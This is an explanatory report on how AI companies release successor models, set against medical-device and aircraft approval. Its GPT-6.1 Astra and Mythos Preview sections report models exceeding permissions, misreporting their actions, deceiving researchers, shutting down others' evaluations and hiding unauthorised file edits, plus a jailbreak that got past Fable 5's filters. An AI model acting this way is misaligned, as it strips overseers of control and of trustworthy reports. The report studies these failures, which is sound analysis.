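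OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let volunteers try certain updates before launch. It also said it would block releases over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the measurements looked good. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

### When users wanted the old model back

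On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and replaced GPT-4o with it as ChatGPT's default model. The New York Times reported a backlash over GPT-5's colder responses. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing bringing GPT-4o back, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Kirgis and colleagues. In October, Kirgis and colleagues could still choose GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website with a paid subscription.

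In their tests on the website, GPT-4o behaved badly about three times as much as GPT-5. GPT-5 pushed back more and flattered less, though it still flattered the simulated user nearly once per turn. Some users therefore rejected a successor that was safer by these measures. They may still have had good reasons, because the tests covered delusions and conspiracy theories, and a person who used GPT-4o to write stories might have found it better at that.

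The episode shows that attachment to one version doesn't always carry over to the next, even when both come from the same company and appear in the same product. We can't tell from it how often this happens, because people who complain are not a representative sample and most users may have carried on without much thought. Attachment also differs from trust, since someone could miss GPT-4o's warmth and still trust GPT-5's answers more.

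### The successor that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. In Astra's system card, which sets out its test results, OpenAI said that the model was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary written within days of the September launch, concluded that the new model already existed and that most of its training could be done within a week. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

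In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

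Both faults matter more in a model that works alone, and GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better at working without human help. Someone who reads only the final report, instead of checking each step, can't stop the model from exceeding its authority and has to rely on the report being true.

The version numbers didn't predict this. The change from 5.6 to 6 looked large and, by OpenAI's account, made the model better at following restrictions, while the change from 6 to 6.1 looked small and made it worse in both evaluations. Small changes may still be safer on average, as the Gemini grading results suggest, but a customer can't decide whether a new version needs testing by how much the version number changed.

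OpenAI avoided a bad release because it tested GPT-6.1 Astra separately instead of relying on the good results of a model only weeks older. The decision was easier than the one in April 2025, though, because this time the test results were bad, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI would now halt a launch because of testers' impressions alone.

Outsiders also have little information to judge by. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said that people couldn't tell from the published information how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the halt but wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might leave the underlying problem in place. GPT-6.2 Astra, which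 OpenAI did release, rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests. That is encouraging, but a low rate of cheating isn't a direct measure of whether the model reports its actions accurately.

### What the remedies cost

Fixed model versions protect customers best against silent updates. A business that specifies a dated snapshot can keep using the model it tested, although the provider may still change the filters around it. It also keeps that model's faults and misses later improvements. In Yu and colleagues' tests, upgrading from Llama 3 to 3.1 broke 6.7% of grades, while reverting to Llama 3 broke 21.8%.

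The provider has to keep old models running, which takes money and computing power. In 2023, OpenAI maintained its snapshots for only a few months, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Customers who pin a version therefore have to move to a newer one eventually, and may then have to skip several versions at once.

Before switching to a new model, a business can rerun cases that the old model handled correctly. If the update breaks 2% of such cases, a test of 50 has a 36% chance of missing the problem, while a test of 300 will almost certainly catch it. If all 300 pass, the business can be 95% confident that the update breaks no more than about 1% of similar cases. Collecting the cases and checking the answers takes much more work for legal advice than for arithmetic.

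Publishing notes on what changed costs much less. In 2023, Willison thought that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story" in the argument over GPT-4, because developers couldn't build dependable software on a platform that kept changing without explanation. But a company can only describe changes it knows about. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so even careful notes would probably have left out the most important change.

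Advance notice gives customers time to test a new version, but it can delay urgent repairs. If OpenAI had been required to give users 30 days' notice of every change, it would have had to leave the flattering version of GPT-4o in place for a month. An exception for emergencies, with an explanation afterwards, would solve this, but the company would then have to decide what counts as an emergency.

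Parallel access lets people compare the old and new versions on their own work and keep using the old one for tasks where they know it does well. But the provider has to pay to run both, and any harm the old model does continues. When GPT-4o stayed available, the people most attached to it kept access to a model that was more likely to encourage delusions.

A program could in principle choose between the versions. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In three examples, this caught between 29% and 40% of the regressions. Those figures use the better warning sign for each update, which they picked after seeing the results. But the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly, and only one example showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

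## What did limited releases of language models show before wider release?

A company can give a chatbot's new model to a small group of users first, watch what happens, and widen access if nothing goes badly wrong. If it switches everyone overnight, it learns about the new model's faults from all its users at once.

### The case for releasing in stages

OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment. In a 2023 statement on safety, the company argued that it couldn't predict every way people would use or abuse its systems, so "learning from real-world use is a critical component" of making them safer. It also argued that "society must have time to update and adjust" to more capable AI. A school, for example, can rewrite its exams more easily if chatbots improve a little each year than if they improve all at once.

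A company can learn from a limited release only if it looks for problems and is willing to change or withdraw the model. Going slowly is enough to give society time to prepare, as long as people know what is coming and can do something about it.

Critics of the policy worry that each stage without an incident makes people more confident about the next, even if it could not have revealed the danger. Suppose a safe model has a 95% chance of getting through a small release without an incident, and a dangerous one has a 90% chance. Someone who starts out 50% sure that a model is safe should be about 51% sure after one such release, and only 55% sure after four. Four releases without an incident would reassure most people far more than that.

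### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2, a text generator announced in February 2019, was the first language model that OpenAI released in stages. OpenAI feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

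Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and worked with university researchers. Readers gave text from the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, and text from the largest version 6.91. OpenAI's detection program recognised about 95% of the largest version's output. Other researchers showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI published the full model after finding "no strong evidence of misuse".

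Watching forums can reveal amateurs discussing a spam campaign, but it probably won't reveal a government's propaganda unit, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. Each release decision also relied on experience with a smaller model than the one OpenAI was about to publish. By November, holding back the largest version protected the public less, because two students had published their own copy of it in August.

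### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted powerful models before releasing them widely, and their releases overlapped.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic expanded the programme | About 150 more, once they met its security requirements |
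| 9 June | Anthropic released a newer model in two forms | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: existing partners |
| 12 June | The US government imposed export controls | No customers, for either form |
| 26 June | The government cleared Mythos 5 for some partners, and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 | Selected organisations in each case |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | The public |
| 9 July | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 generally | The public |

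Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its staff first. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company was worried enough about the model's abilities to test an early version for 24 hours before staff could use it widely. The testers found no evidence of coherent goals that conflicted with Anthropic's, and internal use began on 24 February.

Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents. A researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation that was running on a server, and it shut down everyone's similar evaluations too, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, it found a way to edit files without permission and kept the edits out of the change history. Anthropic adjusted the training several times to address such behaviour, and found no clear cover-ups in the final version.

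Anthropic says the model's most worrying behaviour emerged only when staff used it under monitoring, which is strong evidence that real use reveals problems that tests miss. The 24-hour check had not included enough long working sessions, and it encouraged testers to look for the most blatant failures.

The same episode shows that a limited release without reported incidents can be weak evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic had also shared some early versions with a small number of outside users, who reported no serious incidents of this kind. Inside the company, attempts to conceal a broken rule occurred in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. At that rate, a pilot with 10,000 interactions would have a better than 90% chance of containing none.

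In April, Anthropic decided against a general release, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead gave outside organisations access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity.

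Most of the published results are counts of the flaws the model found. In a second post titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported on 22 May that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Experts had checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious, and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

These figures show that the model was useful to defenders, but not that it would be safe to release publicly. Anthropic watched for misuse but did not block partners' suspicious requests, because legitimate security work can look like an attack. It planned to try new filters on a less dangerous Opus model instead, so Glasswing couldn't show whether filters would prevent misuse of a model as capable as Mythos.

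Anthropic also failed to limit access to the people it had chosen. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. According to Fortune (2026), one of them was a contractor, and the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. They were still using it two weeks later, so anyone who treats Glasswing as a trial with vetted users has to account for some unvetted ones.

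### Fable 5 and the export controls

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards to release a model like Mythos Preview to the public. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) again said the company had "yet to develop" these safeguards. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. It may have finished the safeguards that week, or it may have been describing nearly finished work cautiously, but outsiders could not tell which.

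Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two forms of a newer model than the one the partners had been using. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 had extra classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, and it passed risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. So the model, the filters, the users and the permitted uses all changed between April and June.

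The evidence for releasing Fable 5 came mostly from testers Anthropic had asked to attack it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private companies and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to bypass the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, although the British institute had made some progress towards one in a brief test. This evidence was far more relevant to Fable 5's filters than Glasswing's count of software flaws was.

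On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government issued a binding order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its filters should have stopped it from discussing. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave eight other models the same exploit task, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them completed it. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave attackers nothing new.

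The government first let Mythos 5 return to what it called "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong.

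Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the end of the standoff to a single filter tuned to one technique. That makes the decision hard to justify as a safety test. If the technique was as harmless as Anthropic says, the government had little reason to withdraw the model. If it revealed a serious weakness, blocking it was a poor reason to restore the model, because the 99% figure doesn't cover techniques that nobody had reported.

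The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and Anthropic objected that the same standard would stop almost every new model from launching. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear legal process. After the episode, it proposed that companies score each jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. An agreed score would at least give companies and regulators a common measure for discussing a jailbreak.

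### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6, a family of three models led by Sol, on 26 June. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it limited the preview to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. In *GPT 5.6 release*, ndurner names Ethan Mollick, Derya Unutmaz and Peter Gostev as people with early access.

OpenAI wanted to find out whether its safeguards limited misuse and whether they interfered with ordinary work. Partners were good judges of the effect on ordinary work because they could report each time a filter blocked or delayed a harmless request. They were much less useful for studying misuse, because OpenAI had selected people it trusted. To test for misuse, OpenAI relied mainly on specialist testers and on automated attacks, which used more than 700,000 hours of processor time.

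OpenAI separately tested how good Sol was at hacking. Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools, and gave this as one reason for releasing it in phases.

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models generally 13 days after the preview began. It had said at the start that it expected to release them within weeks, and it named no result that would delay the release. Public reports during the preview were largely favourable. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reported the day before the launch that early reviewers were praising the model's speed, creativity and mathematical skill. Even accurate praise of these qualities can give people little information about safety.

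Of the 2026 cases, the release of GPT-5.6 came closest to giving the public the same models that partners had tried. The three models kept their names, and OpenAI gave them the same risk ratings in its preview and general-release reports, with high capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. The filters may have changed in response to partners' feedback. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August, and by then some users had a version that the June partners had never seen. OpenAI assessed the new versions and kept the same safeguards.

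### What trusted partners cannot show

Trusted partners have little reason to attack the model, and could lose their reputations and contracts if they did. In Glasswing, they had no filters to bypass. Paid testers can imitate attackers, but the public collectively has far more time. Anthropic said it had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 10,000 of 200 million users spent an hour trying to defeat the filters, their attempts would total 20,000 hours.

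Rare faults can also go unnoticed in a small release but occur regularly once millions of people use the model. Some effects exist only at scale, such as thousands of applicants sending employers nearly identical letters, and no individual partner would notice them.

Glasswing did reveal one effect of wider release. Mythos Preview found software flaws faster than people could fix them, and some volunteer open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Partners could discover this because the programme gave maintainers a large volume of the same kind of work that a wider release would create.

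Finally, partners use a model for work they already know how to do, or for work their contract allows. Partners who spent a year using Mythos Preview for cybersecurity would learn almost nothing about how it answers a frightened patient or a lonely teenager. Anthropic also urged its partners not to use the model where reckless actions could cause harm that was hard to reverse. This advice was sensible, but to the extent that partners followed it, their experience left out the settings where a failure would matter most.

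### A test or a delay?

Anthropic presented Glasswing mainly as a head start for defenders, who could repair their software before attackers had similar models. Simon Willison thought the risks were credible and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and objected that almost none of the flaws had been fixed. He also criticised Anthropic for withholding details and asking people to trust it. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them, about 14%.

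Anthropic had already addressed some of this. It had said that maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before its details become public, and that it probably didn't know about every repair. Publishing the details of unrepaired flaws would also help attackers. But Fable 5 came out only 18 days after those figures, when the 90 days were probably not over for many of the flaws. Maintainers therefore had only a short head start, and the public's safety depended heavily on Fable 5's filters.

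Even a longer delay would have lost value as competitors caught up. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which measures how well models turn software flaws into attacks. Mowshowitz judged in *GPT-5.6* that Sol still fell short of Mythos overall. Anyone could use Sol, with its safeguards, about three months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

Glasswing doesn't look much like a test that Mythos Preview could have failed. Anthropic didn't publish how many incidents, or what kind of misuse, would have stopped it from releasing a successor to the public, and it based its release decision on filters that the partners weren't using. It also never extended the same trust to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the current Mythos model is still available only to vetted organisations, while the public gets the same underlying model, with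 more safeguards, as Fable 5.2.

Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview was a much better test. Staff used the model for varied, real work under monitoring and found behaviour that earlier checks had missed. The company then retrained the model before giving the final version to Glasswing partners. But it published no standard for passing the test, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's judgement that the improvement was large enough.

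The GPT-5.6 preview was mostly a delay, as OpenAI's own description suggests. The company called it a short-term step towards broader availability and said that government control of early access shouldn't become the norm, because it keeps useful tools from the people who need them. Partners' complaints could improve the filters, but short of a serious incident, nothing they reported in 13 days would probably have stopped the launch. OpenAI did cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that September, after the model failed the company's own evaluations.

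## How do medicine and aviation approve successors to trusted products?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published a standard that a limited release had to meet before the company could release a successor to everyone. Makers of medical devices and aircraft have worked under such standards for decades. In both industries, regulators often let a successor rely on part of an older product's approval, so its maker mainly has to justify the changes.

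### Clearance by comparison

Most medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer picks a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if this raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness and the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA reserves its full review, called premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, such as artificial heart valves.

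Nearly all medical AI has taken the shorter route, 510(k). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market by 2023, of which 668 came through 510(k). Public documents described a study for only 368 of them, and six of those studies were randomised trials.

Comparing each product only with the previous one can miss a decline that builds up over several versions. Suppose a program finds 95% of the tumours in a set of scans, and a reviewer accepts any successor that finds at most 3 percentage points fewer than the version before it. The first successor finds 92%, the second 89% and the third 86%. Each one passes, but the third misses 14% of tumours, nearly three times as many as the original. If the reviewer had compared every version with the original, the second successor would have failed.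 Real reviewers don't apply one fixed margin like this, and many successors are better than the products they are compared with, but this method of comparison doesn't guarantee that they will be.

Confidence also falls with each added comparison. An assessor who is 90% sure that each of three successive devices is no worse than the one before it may be only 70% sure that all three claims are true.

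Some real chains are far longer than three steps. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the ancestry of the synthetic sheets that surgeons use to support weak tissue. One mesh, on sale before the US began regulating devices under its 1976 law, had 183 descendants. Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each, and the researchers found no public clinical data for any of them. The FDA may have seen unpublished evidence, but a surgeon could not have found out what these approvals ultimately rested on.

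A device's task can also change along a chain of predicates. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter et al., 2023) mapped the predicates of AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third descended directly from a device without AI. In radiology, the AI's task changed frequently from one generation to the next, which the researchers considered a safety concern. Only a few recalls might have involved the AI components, so their concern was mostly about potential harm.

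According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, the AI devices cleared through 510(k) in 2024 cited 141 different main predicates, the earlier devices they were compared to, and 50 of those did not use AI. Fourteen predicates supported more than one new device that year. Half of these fourteen had been on the market for about 1.4 years or less, so the FDA can clear a successor based on an older product that does not yet have much of a track record.

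### Do recalled devices have recalled descendants?

Manufacturers may use a device as a predicate even if it has had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, which indicates a high probability of serious harm or death. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices with Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. It identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44%) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall.

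That percentage alone is a weak measure of risk because it leaves out the devices that had recalled predicates and caused no trouble. The study therefore also compared devices descended from recalled predicates with matched controls. The descendants were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

*Association between regulatory submission characteristics* (Everhart et al., 2023) looked for similar patterns among 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018, of which manufacturers had recalled 4,007. Devices were more likely to be recalled if their predicates had at least three recalls, according to *JAMA article says three recalls for predicate devices drives recalls* (McCarty, 2023). Devices that cited several predicates also had more recalls, possibly because a manufacturer can combine the design of one device with the materials of another, and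 nobody has experience with the combination.

These associations are a good reason to review a device more closely when its predicate has been recalled, but they don't prove that a fault passed from one device to the next. Infusion pumps can harm people in more ways than tongue depressors can, so a pump and its descendants may all be recalled because pumps are hard to build. Matching can only partly remove such differences. A careless company may also produce several bad devices that are otherwise unrelated. And manufacturers sometimes choose a recalled device as the predicate because they want to sell a version with the fault repaired.

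The absolute risk also matters. According to the National Center for Health Research's *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, the FDA responded that fewer than 150 recalls in five years should be weighed against 120,000 devices. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which followed devices authorised from 2008 to 2017, found that 510(k) devices had a 0.9% chance of a Class I recall within nine years. If a recalled predicate multiplied that chance by 6.4, about 94% of its descendants would still have no Class I recall in that time.

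In the same study, devices that had passed the full review had a 5.8% chance of a Class I recall, more than six times that of 510(k) devices. The full review goes to the devices that were most dangerous to begin with, so their higher recall rate doesn't mean that thorough reviews make devices dangerous. Neither this comparison nor the ones in JAMA can show what would have happened to the same device under a different review.

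### Approving changes before the maker makes them

A manufacturer that retrains the AI model in a medical device may need a new clearance for every significant change. Since 2022, US law has also let the manufacturer describe future changes in its first application, in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without seeking clearance again. Under the European rules for car software, by contrast, the authority reviews a relevant change after the carmaker has developed it.

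The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 version. In a plan, the manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The explanation covers the data, the retraining method, the scores the new version must reach and how users will be told about the change. The device must keep its intended use, and the FDA recommends including only a few changes, each specific enough to test.

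The FDA's 2024 version illustrates the limits with invented devices.

| Device | Change that can follow under the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable | Fewer false alarms, with detection close to the original's | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions for a doctor | Use on more phones, if their cameras are good enough | Use of heat-sensing cameras, or a version for patients |
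| Software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Finding more of the misplaced tubes | Also looking for collapsed lungs |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Better settings for a group of patients with little earlier data | The same improvement, tested against a different standard from the one in the plan |

Most of the changes in the last column are capability steps. The collapsed-lung function needs a new submission even though, in the example, it is as accurate as the feeding-tube function. The intensive-care monitor's manufacturer retrains the model to detect more cases of instability, then notices that it can also predict them. AI developers often discover abilities by accident like this. The FDA says the old plan doesn't cover the monitor's new ability, because nobody agreed in advance how to test its predictions.

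The ventilator example is even stricter. The FDA had approved that exact improvement, but the approval no longer applied because the manufacturer couldn't use the reference standard it had promised. A company that departs significantly from its plan without a new submission risks having its product seized.

The monitor's manufacturer must also compare each retrained model with the original device, so small losses of accuracy can't add up over three updates, as they do in the tumour example. A company that cites the monitor as a predicate must also compare its own product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. But if the FDA later clears a modified version in a new submission, that version can become a predicate, and companies can then compare new products with it instead.

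Most AI medical devices have no predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 alone, or 16.7%. The two groups evidently compiled their lists of devices differently.

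In the public documentation for these plans, Dabek and colleagues found a list of changes for 90% of them, but a way of notifying users for only 74%. Of the plans with a notification method, 70% relied on labels or instructions and 33% on messages in the device's interface. A doctor who has used the same program every day for two years is unlikely to reread the instructions, and so may not notice some of these updates.

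Dabek and colleagues don't know why so few manufacturers use the plans. One likely reason is that a company has to foresee its changes when it applies, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that makers of innovative AI often can't. They can predict that they will retrain a model on more scans, but can't easily predict what kind of model they will want in three years.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

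In aviation, the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a successor inherits an approval and also gains a new function. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the 737 in 1967. On 8 March 2017, it approved the MAX by amending the 737's type certificate, the document that approves an aircraft's design. The MAX was the 12th derivative of the original plane, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. Two MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed a total of 346 people.

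The FAA's changed-product rule determines which safety standards a modified aircraft must meet. By default, these are the standards in force when the company applies for approval. But the company can meet older standards if the change is not significant, if the change doesn't affect the part in question, or if meeting the newer standard would be impractical or add little safety. A new plane can therefore be approved under standards from several decades. FLYING reports that the FAA accepted Boeing's arguments against installing a modern crew-alerting system on the 737 MAX. Such systems tell pilots what has failed and help them decide what to deal with first. The crews in both MAX accidents faced several confusing warnings at once.

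A new software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), played a central role in both crashes. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added MCAS to bring the nose down by moving part of the tail.

In its first design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only when sensors measured both a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a high g-force, and it could move the tail by at most about 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition because slow manoeuvres don't produce much g-force, and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees per activation. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. With these changes, a single faulty angle sensor could make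 MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, shortly after take-off.

Boeing had turned a minor function into one that could crash the plane. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had given the FAA no certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not.

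Those officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals while they still believed that it worked only at high speed. Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* describes how Boeing had also sought to avoid simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required such training, which gave it a financial reason to present the MAX as a 737 that pilots already knew. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

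Boeing had assumed that pilots would counter a false activation within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator. The day before the Indonesian crash, MCAS activated wrongly on the same aircraft, and the flight landed safely after a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem. The next crew had no such help. The earlier flight is an unusually clear case of a person's correction hiding how dangerous a system was.

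The FAA might have caught the problem, but it had delegated some of the certification work to Boeing employees. House investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, which the committee took as evidence that the rules were flawed. The amended certificate's share of the blame is less clear. A new certificate would have required modern crew alerts and removed much of the incentive to make the MAX seem familiar. But the FAA had to assess MCAS either way because it was new to the 737, and Boeing could have given the agency the same outdated description.

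Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any changes to them, including systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical new design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. It must also approve each employee who acts on its behalf at a manufacturer.

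The law left amended certificates in place and required the FAA to reconsider the changed-product rule with other countries. It also set a two-year deadline, after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without modern crew alerts. Two more versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval when the deadline arrived. Congress exempted them because, even after 346 deaths, lawmakers saw some value in consistency with the older planes. In exchange, Congress required two new safety features across the MAX family, one of which lets pilots silence false stall warnings.

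### The case for inherited approval

Regulators have some reason to treat a successor as a modified version of a product they already approved. Most changes to a device or an aircraft are small, and a regulator that re-examines the unchanged parts has less time for the parts that changed. When a manufacturer resubmits a device, the FDA says it focuses on whatever has changed most. Similar designs can also be safer, because a pilot who moves between two versions of an aircraft, or a nurse who moves between two pumps, is less likely to press the wrong button if the controls match.

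Full reviews cost more and take longer, and *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites an argument that strict requirements could limit innovation. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who co-authored the study of 35,176 devices, defended the shorter route after publishing those results. She said it "energizes innovation and competition", though she wanted more guidance for devices with risky characteristics (Medical Xpress, *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls*, 2023).

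Delaying a safer product can also injure people. Suppose a redesigned infusion pump would prevent 40 serious injuries a year, and a full review would delay it by 18 months. About 60 people would be injured during the delay. If there is a 5% chance that the new pump has a hidden fault that only the full review would find, the review would be expected to prevent more injuries than it allows only if the fault would injure more than 1,200 people before somebody noticed it (60 ÷ 0.05). That is unlikely for a pump used in a few hospitals with good reporting, but easier to imagine for an aircraft or for software that millions of people use.

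Even a full review may miss a fault. Mooghali and colleagues found that a meaningful proportion of high-risk medical devices had serious safety problems after approval, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation*. The main studies behind these approvals typically lasted six to nine months, and many problems appeared only after more patients had used the devices for longer.

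### Where inheritance holds up

Fibresolve, an AI program that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, is an example of an inherited approval backed by good evidence. Its maker updated the program under a change control plan that the FDA had authorised with the original. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the update had to reach the same scores as the original device on patients whose data the developers had not used for training, and do no worse than the previous version in each subgroup of patients. The program's job stayed the same, and the maker had agreed to the pass marks before it knew the results. The tests measured diagnostic accuracy, so they don't show whether patients did better.

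The MAX lacked several of these protections. Boeing gave MCAS a much larger role late in development, and should then have submitted a new safety assessment to the FAA. The people deciding on pilot training were judging an outdated version of the software. Even an honest comparison with the older 737 could not have helped them, because that plane had nothing like MCAS.

Inheritance also depends on someone noticing when a successor does worse. Two plane crashes are hard to miss, but an AI model may lose accuracy slowly as patients or scanners change. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of harmful events can't capture this gradual decline, because it doesn't count as a reportable event. A predicate with a clean record could therefore have been getting worse without anyone having to report it.

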